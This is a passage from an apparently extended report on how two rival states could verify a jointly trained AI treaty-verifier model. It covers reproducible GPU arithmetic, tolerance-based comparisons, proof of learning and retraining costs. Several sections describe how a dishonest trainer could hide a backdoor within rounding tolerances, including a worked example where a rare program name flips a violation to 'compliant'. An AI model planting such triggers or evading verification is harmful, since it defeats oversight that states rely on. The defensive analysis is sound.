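Rounding nearly always gives two GPUs the same result, but training involves so many numbers that some fall close to a rounding boundary, the halfway point between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers. One GPU's result can then be just below the boundary and round down, while the other's is just above it and rounds up. When Srivastava and colleagues used rounding alone, the models still diverged. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes the same weakness when running models rather than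 training them. Three types of NVIDIA GPU computed different outputs even with all calculations in 32 bits. The models mostly chose the same words only because the differences were usually too small to change the choice.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore have one party, the trainer, log which way it rounds. The other, the auditor, repeats the training and copies the trainer's choice only where their rounded results would otherwise differ. For example, if both round to whole numbers and the trainer rounds 2.4999 down to 2, an auditor who gets 2.5001 should also round down to 2. But if the trainer rounds 2.9999 up to 3 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both already round to 3, and copying "up" would take the auditor to 4.

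A threshold prevents this mistake. The trainer records a rounding direction only if the result is further than the threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise records "ignore". Srivastava and colleagues set the threshold for each kind of operation by measuring how much its results differ between GPUs. The rounding boundary is always halfway between neighbouring numbers, or 0.5 of the gap. The threshold was 0.305 of the gap for convolutions, which add up many products in image models, and 0.499 for normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. Normalisation results hardly differ between GPUs, so nearly all of their log entries are "ignore".

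They tested the method on three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from random starting weights. They also took an existing language model, the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, and trained it further on Shakespeare. The results were identical for every pair of GPUs. Compared with a run that did no rounding and wrote nothing to disk, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

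Training GPT-2 produced 18 to 20 megabytes of compressed logs per step, so a run of 100,000 steps would fill about two terabytes. The auditor needed to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step on average, and never more than about one in ten million of those in the log, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which entries the auditor will need.

Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees disagreements between GPUs will always stay within the extra digits. They add that the method needs a more precise format than the model uses, while most developers train in less precise formats to save time and memory.

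### The freedom of whoever writes the log

One state has to write the log and the other has to follow it, so the second run is not independent of the first. This is a problem for rivals, and a fixed order of operations avoids it.

Srivastava and colleagues consider how a dishonest trainer could exploit this. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the points where the auditor's result will fall close to a rounding boundary. At each of these points, the auditor will accept rounding in either direction. With *n* such points, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. In a treaty, the trainer would know the GPU because the two states would have told each other which chips they use.

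They reply that the trainer cannot add whatever behaviour it wants, such as a particular backdoor. It can only choose among models that follow from the agreed data and settings and differ in a few roundings. They add that changing the order of the training data alters a model far more than changing the GPU does, so a client who would accept any random order is unlikely to object to a model the trainer obtained by choosing its roundings. They also say the effects of a manipulated log need more study.

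The reply is weaker between states than between a company and its client. The states would draw their seeds jointly because neither would let the other choose the order of the data. The measured gap between GPUs also comes from honest runs, in which nobody chose the roundings to reach a goal. At 20 corrections per step, a run of 10,000 steps would contain 200,000 corrections. Trying every combination would be impossible, but nobody has shown that a long search would find nothing useful.

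The second state could partly protect itself. In the published procedure, the auditor follows a recorded rounding direction whenever its own rounding went the other way. A cautious state would accept such a correction only if its own result lay close to the rounding boundary, and would treat any other correction as evidence of cheating. It could also limit the number of corrections it accepts.

Coarser rounding might remove the need for a log. When Srivastava and colleagues cleared the last five bits of each 32-bit number, the auditor needed no corrections in either test. Clearing six bits had little effect on the models' performance, although training took longer. Two states that rounded this heavily could train separately without a log and investigate any mismatch. In a longer run, a result could still fall near a rounding boundary, and the states would then have to agree on how to round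 that number.

### Sums that do not round

The methods above that keep floating-point sums still produce rounding errors, but are designed to produce the same errors on both sides. Rhyner and colleagues instead compute each sum exactly and round once at the end. An exact sum has only one value, so every chip that uses this method gets the same answer, whatever the order of the additions.

Modern GPUs contain special circuits for multiplying matrices in low precision, and different makers' circuits round intermediate results differently. Two such chips can therefore produce different bits even when software gives them the same numbers in the same order. Fixing the order doesn't make results match across manufacturers unless the software also avoids these circuits or uses whole numbers, as OPEN-1B mostly does.

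Exact sums are normally slow, but MXFP4 makes them fairly easy because it stores so few values. Each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with a block of 32 numbers. Counted in halves, the values before scaling are whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two of them is a whole number no larger than 144. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If all the blocks have the same scale, a GPU can therefore add more than 116,000 such products in FP32, in any order, without rounding. When the scales differ, products from blocks with larger scales count as larger whole numbers, so fewer can be added before the sum may need rounding.

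CertiSum, their software, checks whether the GPU can compute each entry of a matrix product without rounding. Each entry combines a row from one matrix with a row from another. The program multiplies the sum of the absolute values in one row by the largest absolute value in the other to get an upper limit on the size of every partial sum. If the limit is low enough, the GPU's ordinary result is exact and the program keeps it. If not, the program tries tighter limits and, if those fail too, recomputes the entry with numbers wide enough to avoid rounding. On web text, 99.2% of the entries fitted within FP32. For some parts of training, including attention, which lets a language model relate words to one another, the program skips these checks and uses the wider numbers from the start.

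Rhyner and colleagues then repeated the comparison in which losses under standard software had differed from the first step onward. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, with one GPU and with four. The losses matched exactly at every step, and so did the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states. On the AMD chips they also changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps, and the result still matched a single-GPU run.

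On larger inputs, each step took 12% to 61% longer than in the same 4-bit training without the exact sums. Training was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training, because 4-bit arithmetic is much faster. The slowdown depends on the data, since some data produce more sums that need recomputing. Training on source code instead of web text lengthened each step by 16% to 22%.

The test ran for only 200 steps and covered about 820,000 tokens, compared with OPEN-1B's 400 billion. When four NVIDIA GPUs matched four AMD GPUs, the work was divided so that each sum stayed within a single GPU. Sums across GPUs were tested only on AMD hardware. Every other operation in training, not just summation, must also give identical results on both chips.

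### What has matched so far

| Work | Largest model trained | Hardware | Evidence of a match | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights (further training) | Three NVIDIA GPU types | Identical weights for every pair of GPU types | 20–70% |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama-1B | NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | Fixed order by design; public demonstration on a processor and a GPU | 67–374% |
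| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B, 1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 48 NVIDIA H100s; replay tools for x86, ARM and Apple chips | Hash checks of steps repeated on the same cluster | 420–580% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | Identical losses, weights and optimizer states | 12–77% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each group used a different kind of ordinary training as its baseline. Among these results, Rhyner and colleagues matched the largest model across manufacturers. Donaghy and colleagues carried out by far the longest run and claim the widest range of hardware. No group in the table has trained a model from start to finish on two makers' chips and compared the final weights.

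More groups have worked on running models reproducibly than on training them that way. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that give the same answer to a request however many other requests the computer is handling. According to Rhyner and colleagues, these kernels take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary ones and don't cover gradient calculation or chips from different makers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* introduces ReproFuse, which produced bit-identical outputs for one common type of layer on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical language-model outputs from ARM and x86 processors using only whole-number arithmetic.

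These results would help the two states check that the installed verifier model gives the verdict it should. They solve only part of the training problem, because the gradients, the way they are combined across chips, and the weight updates must match too.

The table includes no Chinese chips, which matters for any treaty between the United States and China. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much language model outputs vary on Huawei's Ascend 910 and three NVIDIA GPUs, but it covered running models, not training them. If one state insisted on training with Ascend chips, whole-number arithmetic or exact sums would probably be the best starting point, because neither requires the two chips to round intermediate results in the same way.

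Before signing the recipe, the states could test whether their machines produce identical weights by each running its first few hundred steps and comparing the hash of every checkpoint. This would take fairly little compute. A successful trial would not guarantee identical final weights, since the chips might process an unusual number differently much later in training.

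## Whether a near match can replace an exact one

If exact matching proves too slow or too restrictive, the two states could accept weights that match within a set tolerance. This would catch large departures from the training recipe. However, nobody has shown that the tolerance can be narrow enough to rule out a backdoor, because the margin needed for rounding differences also leaves room for deliberate changes.

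### Three ways to measure closeness

The most obvious test compares the finished models. If W_A and W_B are the two states' final weights, the distance between them is

D = ‖W_A − W_B‖

The bars mean that the states square the difference between each pair of corresponding weights, add up the squares and take the square root. If two weights differ by 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest agree, D is 0.5. The models match if D is below the agreed tolerance, δ.

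The states could instead compare one stretch of training at a time. One state saves a checkpoint, Wₜ, and another *k* steps later, Wₜ₊ₖ. The other state loads the first checkpoint, replays the *k* steps and gets its own result, Ŵₜ₊ₖ. *SciCheck* divides the gap between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the replay:

e = ‖Ŵₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ / ‖Ŵₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ‖

If *e* is 0.01, the results differ by 1% of that movement.

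A third test ignores the weights and compares what the models do. Both models read the same *n* test logs, and the states calculate how often they disagree:

r = (number of logs with different verdicts) / n

To set a tolerance for any of these tests, the states would run the recipe honestly several times, measure the spread between runs and add a safety margin. In *SciCheck*, the checking party replays stretches of its own run and applies the rule

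δ = max(m × e_max, δ_min)

Here e_max is the largest error in those replays, *m* is the margin, and δ_min stops the tolerance from shrinking to almost nothing. Setting the tolerance this way prevents a dishonest trainer from inflating it. But a state that replays its own run on its own chips may measure too small a spread, since its rival's chips may round differently. The rival's honest work could then fail the check.

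### Why finished models are hard to compare

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far apart honest runs end up. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same batches. The two resulting models were almost as far apart (0.955 times the distance) as two models of the same design with different starting weights and different batches.

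A tolerance on the final distance would have to lie between 0.955 and 1 to pass the honest repeat and reject the unrelated model. It would do little to catch a cheat, because a run with a few poisoned examples would probably drift about as far as an honest one.

When Jia and colleagues replayed single steps from saved weights, the largest error was only about 0.001 on the same scale. Each replay starts from the same weights as the original step, so earlier differences do not carry over. Longer stretches let rounding differences grow more, but replaying 390 steps at a time, about one pass through the data, still kept the error well below that of a full run. The error was also smaller than when they repeated the whole run in PyTorch's deterministic mode, which reduced the final distance only to 0.569, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

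The drift varies greatly from one training task to another. In the GPU comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, drift changed the weights less than 1% as much as a new data order did, but it changed the outputs about 5% as much (0.26 against 5.3). So a small difference in weights did not mean an equally small difference in behaviour. Two states would have to measure the spread between runs of their own recipe. Measuring it for the final weights takes several complete training runs, which is a drawback if they chose a near match to save computing time.

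Jia and colleagues also argue that nobody can repeat a whole run exactly. They treat hardware nondeterminism as fresh random noise at every step, so the number of paths training could take grows exponentially with the number of steps. The argument no longer applies if engineers remove the noise, as they did in the bit-identical runs on AMD and NVIDIA chips. *ReplayAudit* also reports exact replays of all 2,100 steps tested in further training of language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In the runs it compared with ordinary 16-bit training, accuracy differed by no more than 0.011 percentage points.

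### How proof of learning works

In proof of learning, the scheme that Jia and colleagues built on these measurements, the trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid log as one in which every entry satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is one saved set of weights, xᵢ is the data used next, *g* is the training procedure, *d* is a distance and ε is the tolerance. Each saved set of weights must therefore be close to the set that training produces from the previous one.

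In each pass through the data, the verifier replays the stretches where the weights moved furthest between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues reason that honest updates tend to be small, while someone who faked a training history would need a large jump somewhere to reach the finished model. They also use a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random, because otherwise a thief could start from a stolen model and train it a little further. Two states could skip that test, since the recipe fixes the starting weights.

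Jia and colleagues suggest setting the scheme's tolerance to the average of a few of the updates made during training. A tolerance that large could hide the effect of roughly one undeclared training step in each stretch.

The scheme would let a company prove that it had trained a model someone else claimed, or check training it had run on outside computers. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces a convincing log with less work than honest training takes. But a state that wanted to plant a backdoor in a treaty verifier might be willing to do the full training and more.

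### What later work found

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that attackers can produce false logs that pass the check with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. The group included all seven researchers who first proposed the scheme. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

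Some of the weaknesses Fang and colleagues found would be manageable in a treaty. Because the verifier replays the largest updates, a cheating trainer can influence which ones are checked. Two states could instead choose stretches of training at random after the trainer has committed to its log, as *SciCheck* does. Fang and colleagues also could not prove that inventing a training history for an existing model must take as much computation as training it. This matters greatly in an ownership dispute, but much less to states that have already agreed on the starting weights and every batch.

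The tolerance itself is harder to set. The verifier starts to reject honest logs if it is too narrow and to accept false ones if it is too wide. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can choose the best value without a precise model of how noise affects training, and no such model exists. They did find that careful settings help. One earlier attack depended on a tolerance of 10% over stretches of 100 steps, and it failed when they made both figures ten times smaller. But their own attacks worked across different settings. They suggest checking the direction of each update as well as its size.

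A tolerance check can also miss a substitution in the training data, because different examples can lead to almost the same weights. A log can therefore list one set of examples when the trainer used another and still pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines this problem in the case of a company trying to show that a model no longer depends on someone's data after a deletion request. The paper suggests restricting the training process to make such substitutes harder to find. A joint recipe does this by fixing every batch, so a cheating state cannot search for a convenient batch to declare. It could still train on undeclared data if the result stayed within the tolerance of the declared batch.

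Arun and colleagues conclude that proof of learning and similar methods are "perhaps only applicable to low-value tasks", which would rule out using them for a model that decides whether a rival is breaking a treaty.

### How small deviations add up

Restarting each replay from a saved checkpoint keeps honest errors small, but each replay also leaves out deviations from earlier stretches. If a cheat moves the weights slightly away from their correct values in every stretch and saves the result as the next checkpoint, the verifier starts from the altered weights and measures only the latest deviation.

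Ordinary rounding errors mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. If each of 1,000 stretches of training adds an error of size 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about √1,000, or 32. If a cheat makes every error point the same way, the total is 1,000. Real training could shrink or enlarge these totals, because each step depends on the weights produced by the step before, but measuring only the size of each error would still not distinguish the two cases.

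The states could limit the build-up of differences by comparing results after every stretch of training and both continuing from the same checkpoint. But each time, at least one of them would have to adopt weights it had not computed. The same problem arises at the end of training, because a near match leaves two different models. If the states install one state's model, the other state relies on a file it cannot reproduce.

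### A backdoor within the tolerance

An example with invented numbers shows how a harmful change can pass. A verifier model has one million weights, and two honest copies differ by about 0.001 in each weight, so the distance between them is about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. The states set the tolerance at 1.5 to leave a margin.

The model computes a score for each log and outputs "not compliant" if the score is above zero. Four of its weights are added to the score only when a certain rare program name appears in the log.

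State A trains honestly and then lowers each of these four weights by 0.5, a change of size √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. Combined with the ordinary rounding differences, this puts A's copy about √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 away from State B's, still close enough to match within the tolerance.

The score changes only for logs that contain the program name, where it falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2. A violation that scored 1.2 now scores −0.8, so the model outputs "compliant". Ordinary rounding differences in the same four weights would typically move the score by about 0.002, a thousand times less. The distance formula gives both kinds of difference the same size because it doesn't account for which weights changed or what they do.

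State B could also look for the largest difference in any single weight. A change of 0.5 would stand out against ordinary rounding differences of 0.001. However, if 10,000 weights, rather than four, responded to the program name, lowering each by 0.0002 would have the same effect on the score. Each change would be a fifth of the ordinary rounding difference.

Such a clean change would be harder to make in a real network, which uses the same weights for many inputs, but the distance test does not prevent it.

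### What a million tests would miss

The states might hope to find the backdoor by comparing the two models' verdicts. Suppose they generate a million random logs. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of such logs, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A million random tests have about a 0.005% chance of missing a fault that affects one log in 100,000. Random testing is therefore a good way to find ordinary mistakes, if the test logs resemble real ones.

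Testing is a poor way to find a trigger that somebody chose to be rare. Suppose the trigger is one 64-bit code, and each test log contains a random code of that length. There are about 18 billion billion possible codes, so a million tests have roughly one chance in 18 trillion of including the right one. During an inspection, however, the host produces the logs and could put the code into every log that it wanted the model to pass. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no practical amount of testing would find certain backdoors.

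Allowing some disagreement between the models makes the test weaker still. Honest copies will occasionally give different verdicts when a log's score is close to zero. If the states tolerate up to 100 disagreements in a million, a log that happened to contain the trigger could pass as another borderline case. Comparing the scores as well as the verdicts would help, because a difference of 2 would look suspicious when scores from honest copies differ by a few thousandths.

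### Error limits for each operation

Recent work replaces the single tolerance for a stretch of training with a separate limit for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If two parties start an operation with identical inputs, they can calculate how far apart honestly computed results could be, because they know how many additions the operation contains.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, use a standard limit for adding *n* numbers one after another:

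|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here, *u* is the largest relative error in one rounding, about 0.00000006 in FP32. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This covers the worst case, in which every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, a limit about 16 times tighter holds with at least 99.93% probability.

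Actual differences are usually much smaller than the theoretical limits. Yao and colleagues ran several models on four types of NVIDIA GPU, measured how much the results of each operation differed, and tripled the largest differences to set practical limits. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

They then attacked their own system by changing intermediate results while a model was running, trying to make the model give a chosen wrong answer without exceeding the limits. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even after the tripling, and there were no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. The theoretical limits were less secure. On the language model Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded against the tighter version and up to 12.6% against the worst-case version. On BERT-large, an older language model, up to 58.6%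 succeeded against the worst-case version.

These figures are encouraging for checking a verdict, but the tests covered only running a model, not training one. Yao and colleagues say the method could extend to training if the parties first found the earliest disputed step. They have not tested whether an attacker could build in a backdoor by using the small error allowed at every operation over thousands of training steps. They found that errors did not accumulate from layer to layer in a single pass through a finished model, but training feeds the result of each step into the next, so errors could accumulate there.

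Yao and colleagues also rely on a committee with an honest majority to apply the more secure limits, and, as with *OVIG*, two states alone cannot form such a committee. The theoretical limits need no committee because anyone can calculate them, but some attacks got past them.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to audit commercial AI services that also covers training. The auditor recomputes blocks of the work and compares the resulting weights. The errors were small, but they grew as the blocks covered more layers or more steps. Smaller blocks therefore allow a tighter tolerance but require the trainer to record more. In the tests on running models rather than training them, BF16 produced errors too large for a meaningful check and left a gap that attackers could exploit.

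Tests of one training chip suggest how large that gap can be. *DTX* (2026) describes how the chip's engineers check its results against more precise calculations. They require exact equality for operations that involve no rounding, such as copying data, and use error limits for the rest. For a sum of 4,096 terms, their formula allows a relative error of about 0.0002% in FP32 but about 2% when the chip stores the result in BF16. These limits are suitable for finding faults in the chip, but the engineers did not design them to stop someone who deliberately stays just within them.

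Error limits could still help two states that insist on an exact match. If their hashes differ, they can trace the disagreement to the first operation where identical inputs gave different results. A gap far beyond the theoretical limit would suggest a fault or cheating, while a gap within it would be consistent with a rounding difference their software had failed to remove. In that case, the states could correct the software and repeat the run instead of accepting the mismatch.

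### Proving that a model is close to the best one

For some simple models, the states don't need to compare training runs. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) propose proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best model for the committed data. They were concerned that a trainer who chooses the random seed could bias the result while carrying out every step correctly.

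The method covers models whose training is a convex optimisation problem. The error in such a problem is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Linear regression is an example. If the bowl curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, it has a single lowest point, W*, and a textbook result limits how far any weights W can be from it:

‖W − W*‖ ≤ ‖gradient at W‖ / μ

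In the earlier one-weight example, the squared error is (2w − 3)². At w = 0.9, the weight after one step, the gradient is −4.8 and the curvature is 8, so the best weight is at most 4.8 / 8 = 0.6 away. The best weight is 1.5, which is exactly 0.6 away. The calculation needs only the data and the current weight, however many steps the training took.

Tan and colleagues prove in zero knowledge that a trained model is close to the optimal one, and the size of the statement they prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps. They report that models which pass behave much like the optimal model. Two states with an openly shared recipe would not need the secrecy and could check the distance directly. They would not have to agree on seeds or data order either, because every honest run converges toward the same optimum. They could also make the tolerance very small by training for longer. But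 the optimal model for poisoned data may itself contain a backdoor, so the proof would not show that the data is clean.

A neural network's training error is not convex: it has many low points, and training can end at different ones, so there is no single best set of weights to measure from. A verifier that has to interpret complicated logs would probably be a neural network. The states could use a network to turn each log into a list of numbers and train only a simple convex model on those lists to give the verdict. The proof would then cover the simple model, but the states would still need another way to trust the network.

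## What retraining costs, and whether checking part of it is enough

Training a verifier model with seven billion weights from scratch would cost each state about $120,000 in computing time. Exact arithmetic adds little to this if both states use identical chips, but it could raise the cost to almost $3 million if their chips differ. Replaying only a sample of the steps is cheaper, but it will probably miss a change confined to a few steps, which may be enough to insert a backdoor.

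### The price of one run

A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to about six for each weight and token.

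Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2×10¹² = 8.4×10²² operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* gives the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 as 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the states achieve 4×10¹⁴ operations a second on each GPU. The run takes 2.1×10⁸ seconds of GPU time, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 512 GPUs would finish in just under five days.

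In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the run would cost each state about $117,000. At $4, it would cost $233,000. Neither figure covers trial runs, preparing the data or paying experts to examine the training recipe.

Shavit rejects full reruns of a developer's training partly because each rerun would cost as much as the original. But a government could easily afford to retrain a single verifier model of this size.

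### What exact arithmetic adds

Reproducing a training run exactly costs least when both states use identical chips and software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained Llama 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on eight H100s with settings that made the run repeatable. With these settings, each step took 1.6% longer for inputs of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer for inputs of 8,192. Slowdowns of this size would add $2,000 to $10,000 to the cost of the example run. Most of the delay came from calculating gradients for attention.

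These figures depend on how the GPUs share the work. In the test, each GPU stored part of the weights and fetched the rest as needed, and fixing the order of additions between GPUs added almost no overhead. Larger models often also use tensor parallelism, which divides individual matrix multiplications among GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested the communication this requires and found that the repeatable settings reduced bandwidth between GPUs by at least 64% for large messages.

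If the chips differ, the states could use RepOps, the library that fixes the order of additions. In a test on an A100, training Llama-1B with RepOps took 67% longer than ordinary FP32 training. But most developers train in 16-bit formats such as BF16, which are much faster. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list about 990 trillion operations a second in BF16 and 67 trillion in FP32, a ratio of about 15. If the 67% slowdown also applied to the H100, training with RepOps would take about 15 × 1.67 = 25 times as long as normal BF16 training.

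That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes both formats reach the same share of their peak speed. FP32 arithmetic is slower, so the chip may spend less time waiting for data. If the chip reached 80% of its peak in FP32 and 40% in BF16, the penalty would fall to about 12. The example run would then cost between $1.4 million and $2.9 million.

The published version of RepOps could not do this run because it works on only one GPU. Arun and colleagues did not have a GPU with enough memory to train even an eight-billion-weight model fully in FP32. Instead, they tested a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With RepOps, this took 126% longer than the ordinary FP32 version.

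| Method | Time compared with ordinary BF16 training | Cost of the example run for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no exact match | 1 | $117,000 |
| Identical chips with repeatable settings | 1.02–1.08 | $119,000–$126,000 |
| Whole-number arithmetic, as in OPEN-1B | 5.2–6.8 | $0.6–0.8 million |
| RepOps in FP32 | 12–25 | $1.4–2.9 million |

The exact-sum method that gave matching results on AMD and NVIDIA chips could be much faster than the last two, since it was no slower than ordinary BF16 training, but it needs newer GPUs than the H100.

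### From a small classifier to a frontier model

The same formula gives very different results for other kinds of verifier. The classifier and the fine-tuned model below are invented examples. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the largest openly released models of 2024, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.8×10²⁵ operations for its training.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost if exactness takes 25 times as long |
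|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 100 million | 10 billion | 4 | $8 | $200 |
| Fine-tuned model, without its base | 7 billion | 1 billion | 29 | $58 | $1,500 |
| Mid-sized model from scratch | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 58,000 | $117,000 | $2.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 26 million | $53 million | $1.3 billion |

Small models often use a GPU less efficiently, so the first figure could be several times too low. Even then, each state could train the classifier a hundred times, on every type of chip it owns. For the most expensive model, even a government might hesitate to pay for a second run, especially one that takes 25 times as long.

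How large a verifier the states choose would depend mainly on how hard the evidence is to read. A small classifier might be enough if the logs are tables of program names and running times and the treaty sets simple limits. A verifier that has to work out what unfamiliar code does would need to be larger.

### The base model

In fine-tuning, the states take an existing model, called the base, and train it a little further on examples of treaty evidence. This is cheap because someone else has already paid for most of the training.

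Suppose both states download the same seven-billion-weight model, fine-tune it on a billion agreed tokens and get matching hashes. If the original model was trained on two trillion tokens, they have verified about the last 0.05% of the training. A backdoor planted by the model's maker, or by a spy with access to the maker's systems, could survive the fine-tuning and remain in both copies.

Partial checks have the same gap. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, because they want their method to work for fine-tuning too. They assume that a trainer cannot hide much in those weights, since the checker can inspect them too. That assumption is reasonable when the starting weights come from a seed and anyone can regenerate them, but it is weak when they come from a trained base model, because nobody can interpret that model's weights.

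*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes how a trainer could take advantage of this by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended, to hide what happened earlier. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known pseudo-random generator produces from a short seed. Two states following this rule would have to train the base model themselves.

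### Models that outsiders could rebuild

The two states could build on an existing design for the base model. Some developers publish their data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. Examples include the Pythia models from EleutherAI, a research group, and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Repeating that run without exact arithmetic would take roughly 15,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $30,000.

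Rerunning a public recipe may not produce weights that match the published hash. Both model families were trained with ordinary software, so a rebuild on different chips would probably differ from the original, and the states could not tell whether rounding or an undeclared change had caused the difference. But they would not need to reproduce the published weights. Each state could take the public data and code, modify the code to use exact arithmetic, and train a new base model separately. The states would then compare their two models only with each other.

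OPEN-1B is closer to what they need, because its developers designed it for exact replay. By the same formula, and allowing for its measured slowdown, a full rebuild would take roughly 14,000 to 18,000 GPU-hours and cost about $28,000 to $36,000. Its developers have reported replays only on their own cluster, which is weaker evidence than an independent rebuild. A model this small may also be too weak to interpret complicated logs.

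If a developer has saved exact checkpoints, others can divide the work of rebuilding its model. A hundred clusters could each start from a different checkpoint and replay the training up to the next one. If every replay exactly reproduces the next checkpoint, the clusters have together verified the whole run. This takes as much computation as replaying the run in sequence, but much less time.

### When the hashes differ

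Even with identical recipes and perfect software, two honest states should expect some mismatches. Chips occasionally make undetected errors, called silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours in very large data centres. At those rates, a run of 58,000 GPU-hours would contain 0.6 to 6 errors on average, any of which could change the final hash.

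If the errors are independent, the chance that both states finish without any is about 31% at the lower rate and about one in 100,000 at the higher rate. The states should therefore exchange and compare commitments to every checkpoint during the run. They could then repair an error before training further.

Arun and colleagues designed Verde to find the step where two training runs first differ. Suppose a run has 160,000 steps and each state has saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The states compare hashes of their checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the search to a stretch of 8,000 steps. Both states replay that stretch and save 20 checkpoints within it, which narrows the search to 400 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to 20 steps and then to one.

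Each state has repeated 8,420 steps, or about 5% of the run. Saving 100 checkpoints in each round would reduce this to about 1%. For a model with eight billion weights in FP32, storage for the weights alone would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Many disputes between the states would end during the replay, because a random chip error is unlikely to happen again.

If the disagreement persists, Verde examines the operations inside the disputed step, such as matrix multiplications. Each side lists the operations in an agreed order and records what each one was, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The two sides then look for the first record that differs. It can differ in three ways.

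- **The operation or its connections differ.** The agreed recipe shows which record is right.
- **The inputs differ.** Each input came either from the checkpoint at the start of the step or from an earlier operation. The two sides have already agreed on both, so they can look up the correct hash.
- **Only the outputs differ.** Somebody has to repeat the operation.

A dishonest trainer might try to show one history when checkpoints are compared and another when operations are compared. Verde prevents this by calculating each checkpoint's hash from the records of all the operations in the step that produced it.

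### Who could be the referee

Two states have no client to judge between them, but the referee that Verde requires needs little computing power. Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, and the two sides can divide the work further.

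At that size, the states could publish the inputs and the two claimed outputs and let anyone do the calculation. A third country, a university or an international agency could check it on an ordinary computer that follows the agreed rounding rules. The states would not need the jointly trusted cluster in Shavit's proposal, because neither keeps any part of the recipe secret from the other. They might not want to publish the whole recipe, however.

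A referee could not force a government to accept the result, but it would not need to, because the states install no verifier until the hashes match. A state with the wrong output has to redo the work, so the most it could gain by blaming a deliberate change on a faulty chip is a delay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer could disguise deliberate changes as silent data corruption. This excuse is more useful when only one side trains. An inspector who found one bad step in a sample would have to decide whether it was an accident without having checked the rest.

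Verde can also accept a wrong result. If both runs are wrong in different ways, the referee finds an error in one and accepts the other.

### The chance of missing a few bad steps

If the checking state replays each of its rival's training steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *m* steps are bad, the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − p)ᵐ

This assumes that a replay always exposes a bad step.

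| Share of steps replayed | 1 bad step | 10 bad steps | 100 bad steps | 1,000 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
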